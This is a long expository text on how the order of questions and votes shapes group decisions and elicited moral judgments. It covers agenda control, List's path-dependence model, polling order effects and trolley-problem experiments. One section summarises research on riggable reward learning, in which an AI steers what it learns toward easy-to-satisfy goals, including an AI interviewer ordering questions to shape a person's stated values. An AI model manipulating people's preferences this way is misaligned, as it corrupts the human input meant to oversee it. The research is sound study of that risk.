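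The condition is that choosing from all the options at once gives the same result as splitting them into piles, choosing a winner from each pile, and then choosing between the winners. Somebody with a stable ranking of ten job applicants meets this condition, because the best applicant overall is also the best in whichever pile they are put.

The way options are grouped can change the final choice, even when the chooser follows a consistent rule. Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, or the only slice if there is just one. With slices of 100, 90, 80 and 70 grams on one plate, the guest takes the 90. If the host puts the two largest slices on one plate and the two smallest on another, the guest picks the 90 and the 70, and then the 70 from those. If the 100-gram slice is alone on one plate and the other three are together, the guest picks the 100 and the 80,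 and then the 80. The guest is not being irrational, because which slice is polite to take depends on the others available. A rater who likes moderate answers may behave similarly, so a developer who has raters compare outputs in small batches could get different winners depending on how the outputs are grouped.

Groups can satisfy the condition if they accept a list instead of a single winner. Suppose a committee keeps every option that is at least one member's favourite. It divides the options into piles, applies this rule to each pile, and then applies it again to the survivors. Each member's overall favourite is also their favourite in its own pile, so it survives the first round, and it is still their favourite among the survivors. The final list is therefore the same however the committee divides the options. But a committee whose members all disagree may keep almost every option, and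 a hospital with one kidney has to choose a single patient.

### Votes taken in pairs

Majority voting does produce a single winner, but with only three voters, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. Suppose a panel is choosing between three allocation rules, A, B and C. One member ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

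A chair who wants a decision can hold a vote between two of the three rules and then put the winner against the third. There are three ways to choose the first pair.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner | Final winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B | A |

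When members vote for whichever option they like better at each stage, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three rules adopted by putting it to the vote last.

If members look ahead, the option that enters last never wins, but each agenda still produces a different result, as the last column shows. Suppose the agenda begins with A against B. The member who ranks the rules in the order A, B, C can see that A would go on to lose to C, their last choice, and so votes for B in the first round. B wins, and then beats C. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) works out in general which decision rules a simple agenda can produce when voters look ahead. One requirement, a weakened form of Plott's condition, is that the outcome can be reached by splitting the options into two subsets. The other is that removing an option with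 no majority appeal cannot change the outcome.

With a fourth option, the chair can even get the panel to adopt an option that every member ranks below another. If we add D, a slightly worse version of A, the rankings become A, D, B, C for the first member; B, C, A, D for the second; and C, A, D, B for the third. If the chair starts with A against C, C wins. B then beats C, and D beats B. The panel has adopted D by a series of majority votes, even though all three members prefer A to D.

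With three members and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a circle, so the chance of a circle would be about 6% if every ranking were equally likely for each member. Real opinions are not random, so that figure is not a forecast. No voting rule removes the underlying difficulty entirely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual preferences into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of apparently reasonable assumptions.

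### Why it helps if the options lie on one line

One of those assumptions is that people may rank the options in any way. Dourado, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, points to the best-known exception, where voters' preferences are single-peaked along one dimension. The options then fit on a shared line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

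Suppose the panel's options are "no priority for parents", "a little priority" and "absolute priority". If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks "a little priority" last, because anyone who favors one extreme finds it closer to their view than the other extreme. This is enough to rule out the circle. In the example with A, B and C, each rule is somebody's last choice, so some member would rank the middle rule below both ends however the chair lined them up.

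If an odd number of people are then lined up by their favourite options, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a pairwise vote. Against any option to its right, it has the support of the median person and everyone to their left, who together are a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to options on its left. In a series of pairwise votes, the median favourite therefore wins the first vote it enters and every vote after that, so the agenda makes no difference.

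The condition is hard to meet. If members disagree about dependants, waiting time and age at once, there may be no single line that fits everyone's ranking. Researchers have measured whether discussion brings groups closer to one. Even a line that fits every ranking protects only the voting from order effects. If hearing about the children first moved each member's favourite towards absolute priority, the median favourite would move too, and every agenda would produce the shifted result.

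### Linked propositions decided one at a time

A panel writing principles for an AI faces a further complication because some principles imply others. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) models a person or group that considers propositions one by one. They have an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict they would give on it in isolation. They follow that disposition unless it conflicts with what they have already accepted, in which case the earlier decisions stand. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule, and he thinks it suits courts that follow precedent and governments that would lose credibility by going back on a commitment.

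Let $p$ be "losing a parent does a child lasting harm" and let $q$ be "patients with young children should have priority". A panel of three has these views:

| | $p$ | If $p$ then $q$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent. (Cleo can accept "if $p$ then $q$" because in logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true.) The majority is not consistent, since $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" together imply $q$. What the panel ends up with depends on which proposition it leaves until last:

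- If it leaves $q$ until last, it has already accepted $p$ and the conditional, so it must accept priority for parents, which two of the three members reject.
- If it leaves the conditional until last, it has accepted $p$ and rejected $q$, so it must reject the conditional.
- If it leaves $p$ until last, it has accepted the conditional and rejected $q$, so it must deny that losing a parent does lasting harm.

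In all six orders, the panel overrules its own majority on the last proposition. In List's own example, three members of a government agree that they can increase spending on education, health and defence together only if they raise taxes. A majority favours each increase, but every member opposes higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they keep taxes down and have to refuse the last spending increase they vote on. If they vote on spending first, they have to raise taxes against every member's wishes.

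A single person can have the same problem. List imagines someone who is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that compulsory national service is therefore unjustifiable, but also that national service reduces youth crime, and is therefore justifiable. This person validly concludes that national service is unjustifiable if they consider freedom first, and that it is justifiable if they consider crime first. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions if and only if the propositions the person is initially inclined to accept cannot all be true together. So under this rule, an interviewer who finds that two orders lead someone to opposite conclusions has found an inconsistency that was there at the start. Order makes no difference for someone whose initial dispositions are consistent and include everything that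 follows from them.

A group can still be affected by order when all its members are consistent, because their majority views can be inconsistent, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's are. List shows that no other way of combining votes guarantees the same outcome in every order either, if members may hold any consistent views, every member counts equally, and the process must reach a verdict on every proposition.

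A group can avoid the problem by relaxing any one of those requirements, but each option has a drawback. It can let one member decide everything, or it can require unanimity and leave the remaining questions open, which gives every member a veto. Requiring a large supermajority is less extreme. With $m$ propositions (counting each together with its negation as one), requiring support from more than $(m-1)/m$ of the members is enough to prevent different orders from leading to contradictory conclusions. That is more than two thirds for three propositions and more than 90% for ten. Even then, the group might accept a proposition in one order and leave it undecided in another.

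The remaining condition, which List calls unidimensional alignment, resembles single-peakedness but places people rather than options on a line. It holds if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the median member then agrees with the majority about every proposition, so the majority is as consistent as that member and order makes no difference. Ana, Ben and Cleo can't line up this way. Ana disagrees with the other two about $q$, Ben about the conditional and Cleo about $p$, so all three would need to stand at the ends of the row, which has room for only two of them there.

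The model leaves out that people in a discussion can return to earlier decisions. A panel that anticipates $q$ might reconsider $p$. List mentions a priority-to-the-present rule, under which the newest disposition stands and the group revises earlier decisions to fit, but order can matter there too. A panel could also consider all the propositions together and look for the best consistent set. That would make the order of the votes irrelevant, though the panel would first need to agree on what makes one consistent set better than another.

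### When whoever sets the order cares about the result

If nobody chose an order for its effect, the errors it produces have no particular direction, and counterbalancing can average them out. But someone who wants a certain answer can choose an order that favours it. Suppose that support for a policy varies with the order of the same ten questions, and that across orders it is normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. A company that picks one order at random will usually report between 45% and 55%. A company that tries 20 orders and uses the most favourable one will report about 59% on average, even though every participant answered honestly and the published questions look the same.

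List describes another kind of manipulation, in which participants misstate their views. In the order that begins with taxes, the minister who cares most about defence can vote against health spending, which she supports, so that there is still room for defence when its turn comes. The two kinds of manipulation are connected, because List proves that no individual can gain by misreporting in this way if the outcome would be the same in every order and extra support for a proposition never counts against it. A group that always uses the same order can therefore still be open to misreporting if another order would change the result.

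*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that had to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly about these, and the club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine were members with their own preferences about the fleet, and they had an opportunity to shape the agenda, which they took.

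The club voted only once, so we can't know what it would have chosen under a different agenda. Experiments can test the effect of an agenda by giving comparable groups the same options under different agendas. Levine and Plott (1975), the working paper behind the published article, reports several series of experiments alongside the real case. Levine and Plott conclude that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, but they don't know where that range ends or exactly which principles produce the influence. An agenda for a few hundred fleets also has to group them into questions, so whoever controls it controls more than the order.

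In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order chosen by the chair. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. The other members punished them only weakly for this, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. Manipulation is harder to notice in an interview, because the person answering usually can't see all the questions in advance, as the committee members could with the proposals.

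### Learning processes that an AI can rig

An AI system that interviews people may gain more from some answers than from others. In most current training, a developer learns what people want and then optimizes a model for it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that does both at once, learning its reward function (the rule that scores its behaviour) while trying to earn as much reward as possible. Such an agent can earn more reward by steering what it learns towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

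Their example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career the first parent to answer recommends. What the child learns can therefore depend entirely on which parent it asks first. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the child's reward function favours banking, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if it favours medicine. How bad this is depends on what the child already believes about its parents.

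| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

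A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, by its own choice of actions, which reward function it should expect to end up with. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy (its plan of action), $h$ for a complete history of what it does and observes, and $\bar{R}(h)$ for the average of the reward functions it might have learned after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected result

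$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar{R}(h)$$

is the same for every policy, and if this stays true from any point partway through.

Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition than being unriggable. It requires that the correct reward function depend only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Learning is then ordinary Bayesian updating about something fixed. When the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only tells the child which of two worlds it lives in. When they answer independently, the mother might say banker where the father would say doctor, and then the child's career depends on whom it asks. This process is still unriggable, because the child's expectations are the same whichever parent it asks, but it is influenceable.

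An agent with a riggable process can choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whatever its career turns out to be. A child who knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor still asks her, because it then gets 9 points instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both reward functions, since the banking function would give 10 instead of 9 and the medical function 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind.

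They also trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent at either side, money above and a stethoscope below. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided asking either. Without an answer, it could keep treating the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the reward function it would have learned from either parent.

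Unriggable processes have problems too. In another of their examples, a coin toss will decide which colour an agent plays at chess. The agent is meant to want its own colour to win, but before the toss it can swap its goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

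The same thing could happen to Ines. An AI might interview her about the kidney rule and then be scored on how well it carries out the view it recorded. If it knows that she will support the priority rule only if she hears about the children first, and that this rule is easier to carry out, it has an incentive to start with the children. It can do this without lying to her or leaving anything out.

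Armstrong and colleagues propose making the correct answer a fact that the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time has a reason to write the message itself. Tampering with the envelope achieves nothing if the instruction refers instead to what the person *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on. On the grid, they defined the correct career as the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard, while the corrected agent walked to the mother and averaged 5.0.

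For Ines, the counterpart would be the answer she would have given to a fixed script without the AI's involvement. Somebody has to write that script in advance and define terms such as "asking" precisely enough that the AI can't satisfy them in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward for developers who want people to keep deliberating and correcting the system.

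An uninfluenceable process can still depend on order. The corrected agent on the grid follows the mother's answer only because the designers' default route led to her. If that route had led to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. An order-invariant process, such as counting ballots, can also be riggable, because an AI that can decide who receives a ballot may be able to choose the winner.

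## Experiments on question order and moral judgment

Choosing what Ines hears first lets an AI steer her only if order affects people like her. The oldest experiments on order effects come from opinion polling, where interviewers randomly assign people to one of two question orders. Psychologists later used the same design with moral dilemmas.

### What one survey question does to the next

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. A little over a third of people said yes to letting in Communist reporters when that question came first, and nearly three quarters did when it came second. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and once they had said so, it was awkward to refuse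 Communist reporters the same.

The Pew Research Center found a smaller effect in December 2008. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes the two questions, which asked whether people were satisfied "with the way things are going in this country today" and whether they approved of the way George W. Bush was handling his job as president. *Order Effects for Queries in Intelligent Systems* (Kak, 2018) reproduces the results. Of the 766 people who heard the general question first, 78% were dissatisfied, compared with 88% of the 723 who heard it after the question on Bush. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opinions of Bush hardly depended on order, with 67% disapproving when that question came first and 68% when it came second.

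The Pew result probably arose because the question about Bush brought him to mind before people judged the country. Fairness can't explain it, and neither can new information, since everyone already knew who the president was.

Neither poll tests for path dependence, because the people who judged the country first had not yet heard the question about Bush. The polls therefore compare answers given before a consideration came up with answers given after it, which makes them similar to Ines's interview at the halfway point. If the interviewers had asked the first group about the country again after the Bush question, dissatisfaction in that group might also have risen to 88%.

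### Consistency and contrast

The direction of these effects varies. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) draws on a 2002 review in which David Moore sorted Gallup polls by how question order changed the two answers. In a 1997 poll of 1,002 people, 50% called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 68% said the same of his vice president, Al Gore, when asked about Gore first. When asked about second, Clinton got 57% and Gore 60%. The gap shrank from 18 points to 3, which Moore calls a consistency effect.

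In a contrast effect, the gap between the two answers grows. In 1995, Gallup used the same wording to ask about two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, Dole's lead grew from 21 points when each man came first to 31 when each came second. Sometimes both answers move in the same direction. People were more likely to say that many white people dislike black people if they had just answered whether many black people dislike white people, and vice versa.

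People may have judged Clinton and Gore alike because the two had run for office together, but it would have been hard to predict that Gingrich and Dole would show the opposite pattern. An interviewer therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount from the second answer.

### A regularity across many surveys

Wang and Busemeyer noticed something that order doesn't seem to change. Let $p(A_yB_n)$ be the share of people who say yes to question A and then no to question B, and let $p(B_nA_y)$ be the share who give the same two answers when B comes first. Their "QQ equality" is

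$$p(A_yB_n) + p(A_nB_y) = p(B_yA_n) + p(B_nA_y).$$

The share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. The Clinton and Gore poll comes very close to this if we exclude people who answered neither yes nor no.

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
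| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| One yes and one no (from unrounded figures) | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Asking about Gore first raised the share of people who answered yes to both questions by about seven percentage points and lowered the share who answered no to both by about as much. The total share who gave mixed answers hardly changed.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each. According to Inside Science, there were 70 surveys, 66 of them from Pew, and the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back.

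The equality failed in a poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Mixed answers made up 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Before each question, the interviewer explained what that player had done, so people received new facts between their two answers. Wang and Busemeyer had derived the equality by assuming that only the first answer affects the second, so they expected it to fail here. This limits its use for learning values, because an interview meant to help people reflect will normally give them something new to think about between questions.

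### What the regularity shows about "quantum" models

The derivation uses mathematics from quantum physics. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, prefer the term "quantum-like" because the models make no claim about physics in the brain. The models represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow is to the "yes" direction, the more likely the person is to say yes. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, so the person considers the next question in a different state of mind.

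In the simplest version, the chance of going from one answer to another is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" are 30 degrees apart. Whatever people say first, they have a 75% chance of giving the same answer to the second question, so 25% of the answer pairs are mixed in either order, as the equality requires.

This version also makes a prediction that is clearly wrong. The angle from Clinton to Gore is the same as the angle from Gore to Clinton, so the share of Clinton's supporters who then endorse Gore should equal the share of Gore's supporters who then endorse Clinton. In the Gallup data, the shares are 92% and 74%. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues derived tests from this symmetry, and the simplest models failed them on most of the available data. These tests don't apply to more elaborate models, in which an answer covers several directions,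 and those models still imply the equality. But Blutner and beim Graben (2014), who favour the quantum approach, concede in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* that it brings in extra parameters that may fit the data without explaining them.

Ordinary probability can also produce the equality. Suppose 20% of people repeat their first answer, while everyone else reports a fixed opinion on each question. Repeaters never give mixed answers, so they reduce the share of mixed answers by a fifth whichever question comes first. Order still matters because the repeaters' second answer is a copy of their first. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* develops a family of these repeat-choice models and finds that they account for the survey data about as well as the quantum model.

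So the equality is good evidence of a pattern in answers to adjacent survey questions, but weak evidence for any one explanation of that pattern. Even for adjacent questions it doesn't always hold, since *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) points to experimental data that violate it.

One dispute bears more directly on learning values, because it concerns what happens when an interviewer returns to the first question. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that on many topics people will repeat their earlier answer even after answering another question, and that standard quantum models can't account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 participants, using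 12 sets of issues where order was already known to matter. They report support for the quantum prediction that an answer becomes uncertain again once the person has answered the other question. If so, some people would change their first answer if asked again at the end of the interview, though asking again would not necessarily make the results from the two orders agree.

### Moving a running estimate

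Much of the work that does test for path dependence uses factual questions, and the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed its best-known model in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people keep a running estimate and move it after each new item:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,(x_k - S_{k-1}).$$

In this simplified form, $S_k$ is the estimate after item $k$, $x_k$ is the position that the item supports, and $w_k$ is the fraction of the distance to $x_k$ that the person moves. Suppose someone starts at 50 and always moves halfway. If the first item supports 100 and the second supports 0, they move to 75 and then to 37.5. In the reverse order, they move to 25 and then to 62.5. The last item has more influence, which is a recency effect. With ten items, the last counts for half of the final estimate and the first for about a thousandth.

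The result depends on how quickly a person becomes harder to move. If the second step covers a third of the distance instead of half, both orders end at 50. If it covers only a quarter, the person ends at 56.25 when 100 comes first and 43.75 when 0 comes first, so the first item now has more influence (primacy). Ines also shows primacy in the path-dependent version of her interview, where the later consideration moves her half as far.

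Hogarth and Einhorn also assumed that a negative item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and that a positive item raises it less. The halfway rule already behaves like this, since an item supporting 0 lowers a belief of 75 by 37.5 points but a belief of 50 by only 25. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the model therefore predicts strong recency when some items are positive and others negative, but no order effect when all of them point the same way. For example, if one item closes half of the remaining distance to 100 and another closes a fifth of it, someone who starts at 50 ends at 80 in either order.

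The model also predicts that people given a few simple items will show recency if they make a judgment after every item and primacy if they make only one at the end. With complicated material, they should show recency either way. Over a long series, they should tire and drift towards primacy. An interviewer who asks Ines for a rating after each consideration, to follow her reasoning, could therefore change which consideration has the advantage. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, treat this influence of making a judgment, as opposed to just observing the information, as a separate bias.

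*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports the recency effect that the model predicts for mixed evidence. The effect was stronger when the items were further apart in value, and training participants to understand the task did not remove it. However, an average can hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) found order dependence in only a quarter to a third of participants.

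These experiments show that order effects can remain after people have seen all the evidence. On a factual question, this is an error by the standard of Bayes' theorem, at least if the order carries no information. Whether moral judgments show similar effects is a separate question.

### Reordering the trolley problem

These experiments usually use the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People judge pushing the hiker more harshly than diverting the boxcar, although one person dies in each case.

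Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave similar pairs of cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some pairs compared an action with an omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one. Others differed only in luck, such as whether a drunk driver kills someone. Philosophers rated Switch and Push the same 54% of the time when they saw Switch first and 73% when they saw Push first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics.

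The two researchers had expected the right kind of expertise to protect people from order effects, so they designed a second study to give it a good chance of doing so. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) reports on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, recruited from departments the researchers had not contacted before. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in random order. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

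| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average rating for Switch crossed the neutral point, from slightly good to slightly bad. People gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. A change in the average could come from how people use the scale, since someone who has just given Push a 6 may give Switch a 4 to keep a sensible distance between the two ratings. Scale use does not as easily explain the change in how often people rated the two cases the same.

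*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) offers a simple explanation for the asymmetry. People who have condemned pushing feel some pressure to condemn flipping the switch too, but people who have approved of flipping the switch are still unwilling to approve of pushing. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) makes the stronger claim that order affects judgments only of actions people normally accept, and only when they come right after an action people reject. The 2015 figures fit the general pattern but not the claim that only normally accepted actions are affected, because ratings of Push and Drop also moved, though by less.

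### Whether expertise or reflection helped

In a 2015 study, question order affected philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics. More than three quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem. Those who said they had a stable opinion about it before the study, or claimed expertise on it, were affected as much as the rest. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The difference between those two rises could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that ethicists are less affected by order.

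To encourage reflection, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to weigh arguments on both sides and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case, and prevented them from answering for 15 seconds. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. Reflection affected their judgments, since 39% of them rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't measurably reduce the effect of order, even though the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small reduction.

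Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) presents a large online study of other biases, which adapted five well-known ones to moral scenarios. One was the effect of describing an outcome in terms of people saved or people killed. Expert ethicists showed some of these biases but in places had a slight advantage over laypeople. The study leaves open whether some kinds of training help, but it doesn't weaken the 2015 result on order.

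### Bias, or learning from the earlier case

Suppose someone judges Push first and decides that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. When she reads Switch, she notices that it also involves killing one to save five, and she condemns it. She may only be repeating herself, or she may have found a reason in the first case that applies to the second, in which case it would be odd to call her judgment biased. The same goes for the question about Communist reporters, where the earlier question reminds people of a principle of fairness that they may sincerely hold.

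Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that critics of moral intuition confuse two rules when they say that a reliable judgment shouldn't depend on order. The first rule is that considering one case should never change what people think about the next. There is plenty of evidence that people violate this rule, but the rule is false, because learning from an earlier case is often sensible. The second is that people who have considered all the same cases should reach the same judgments, whatever the order. There is much less evidence that people violate this one. Horne and Livengood add that the second rule, if correct, would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are sensitive to order in the same way.

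The first half of this reply seems right and applies to most of the results above. The Switch rating of 4.2 comes from people who had already read Push, and the 3.2 comes from people who had not. If the second group had been able to revise their ratings after reading Push, they might have moved to 4.2 as well. Each participant rated each case only once, so the ratings can't show whether they would have.

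The second half is less reassuring for a developer. Memory is also sensitive to order, but that doesn't make it safe to train a model on whichever answer one order happened to produce. A developer can accept that moral judgment is generally worth something and still want to know how much of a particular result comes from the order.

After participants had seen both cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether they accepted the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. If people only learn from the cases, both groups should have learned the same things by then and should give similar answers. But in the 2012 study, their answers differed. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 46% when Push came first, as if they had adjusted their principle to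 fit the ratings they had just given.

In 2015 this effect did not reappear. The figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with the other case first, and the margin of error excludes a 16-point gap in the original direction. However, in the second study, unlike the first, half of the participants were told to reflect, many saw Drop instead of Push, and everyone answered two unrelated problems about risk before the question on principles. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which is too few to be conclusive. Non-philosophers showed a small effect in the opposite direction in both studies, which the researchers cannot explain.

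Trolley-problem experiments provide strong evidence that order affects people's judgments of individual cases, but mixed evidence that it affects the principles they hold at the end. Which cases people see may affect those principles more than the order they see them in. In the 2015 study, 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that it is morally better to cause harm in a personal, face-to-face way than at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. This difference is not an order effect, because the two groups considered different cases, but an interviewer can still influence the principle by choosing the cases.

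### How many judgments move

Another reply is that order changes only a minority of judgments, which does not show that people's values in general are unstable. The averages fit this reply. Most people who condemn pushing would presumably condemn it in either order, and the Pew question on Bush got nearly the same result in both orders.

These experiments can't establish the reply, though, because each person saw only one order. The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% to 45%, so the reversal rate is at least 21%, but it could be as high as 69% based on these data alone.

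A small reversal rate can also matter a lot, depending on how the developer uses the answers. If 80% of people oppose pushing the hiker and order shifts that figure by three points, a large majority still opposes it. On Switch, where the average answer is near neutral, the same procedure could record approval in one order and disapproval in the other. A developer is more likely to need help with questions like Switch, because an elaborate procedure is less useful where nearly everyone agrees.

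These results don't show that people lack stable values. Someone can care equally about all six lives, whichever order she sees the cases in, and still be unsure how to weigh a killing against five deaths. The order could then affect her rating without changing what she cares about. A rating on a seven-point scale doesn't distinguish uncertainty about how to apply values from a change in the values themselves.

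### From a few minutes to long reflection

The reflective group spent a minute or two on each case, with no new facts or arguments and nobody to discuss it with. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends thought experiments partly by arguing that ethicists normally consider a case in its theoretical context and beside related cases, and revise their first reactions when other people criticize them. If expertise lies in that process, a questionnaire that collects first reactions to isolated cases will not measure it.

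This objection is weaker against procedures that resemble the questionnaire. A developer who shows people a series of short dilemmas and records each response should expect order effects roughly like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, and should not assume that recruiting experts or asking participants to think carefully will prevent them.

The experiments could overstate or understate how much order matters when people reflect over months or years. Order may matter less once people have come back to every case many times and compared them side by side. It may matter more because a person's first conclusion can affect what she reads next and whom she talks to, whereas participants in an experiment all get the same material whatever they answer.

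Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that their result surprised them. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work helped make the trolley problem famous, would have treated Push and Switch as equivalent in one order but not in the other. But their questionnaire did not measure whether someone had spent decades on a single problem, and the effect was no smaller at any level of expertise they could measure.

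## Experiments on repeated and adaptive elicitation

Participants in the trolley experiments rated each case once, but many elicitation procedures ask people dozens of related questions or hold several sessions over a week or two. Whether this extra practice reduces the influence of order depends on whether people already have the preferences being elicited or form them partly by answering the questions.

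### Discovered and constructed preferences

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. In their view, beginners may misread the options or not take the task seriously, but practice and feedback should correct such mistakes. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. Many psychologists think instead that people construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the situation brings to mind. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe these views as opposite extremes. Between them they place most researchers, who believe that people construct preferences mainly when a type of choice is new to them.

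Suppose two groups start with different questions and then answer many more. If the questions uncover preferences people already have, the groups' answers should converge as people correct their early mistakes. But if the first answer helps create the preference, the groups' answers may continue to differ however long the interview lasts.

### An arbitrary first number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this in six experiments. In the first, they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

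Students with above-median social security numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product, even though the numbers had no bearing on what the products were worth. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

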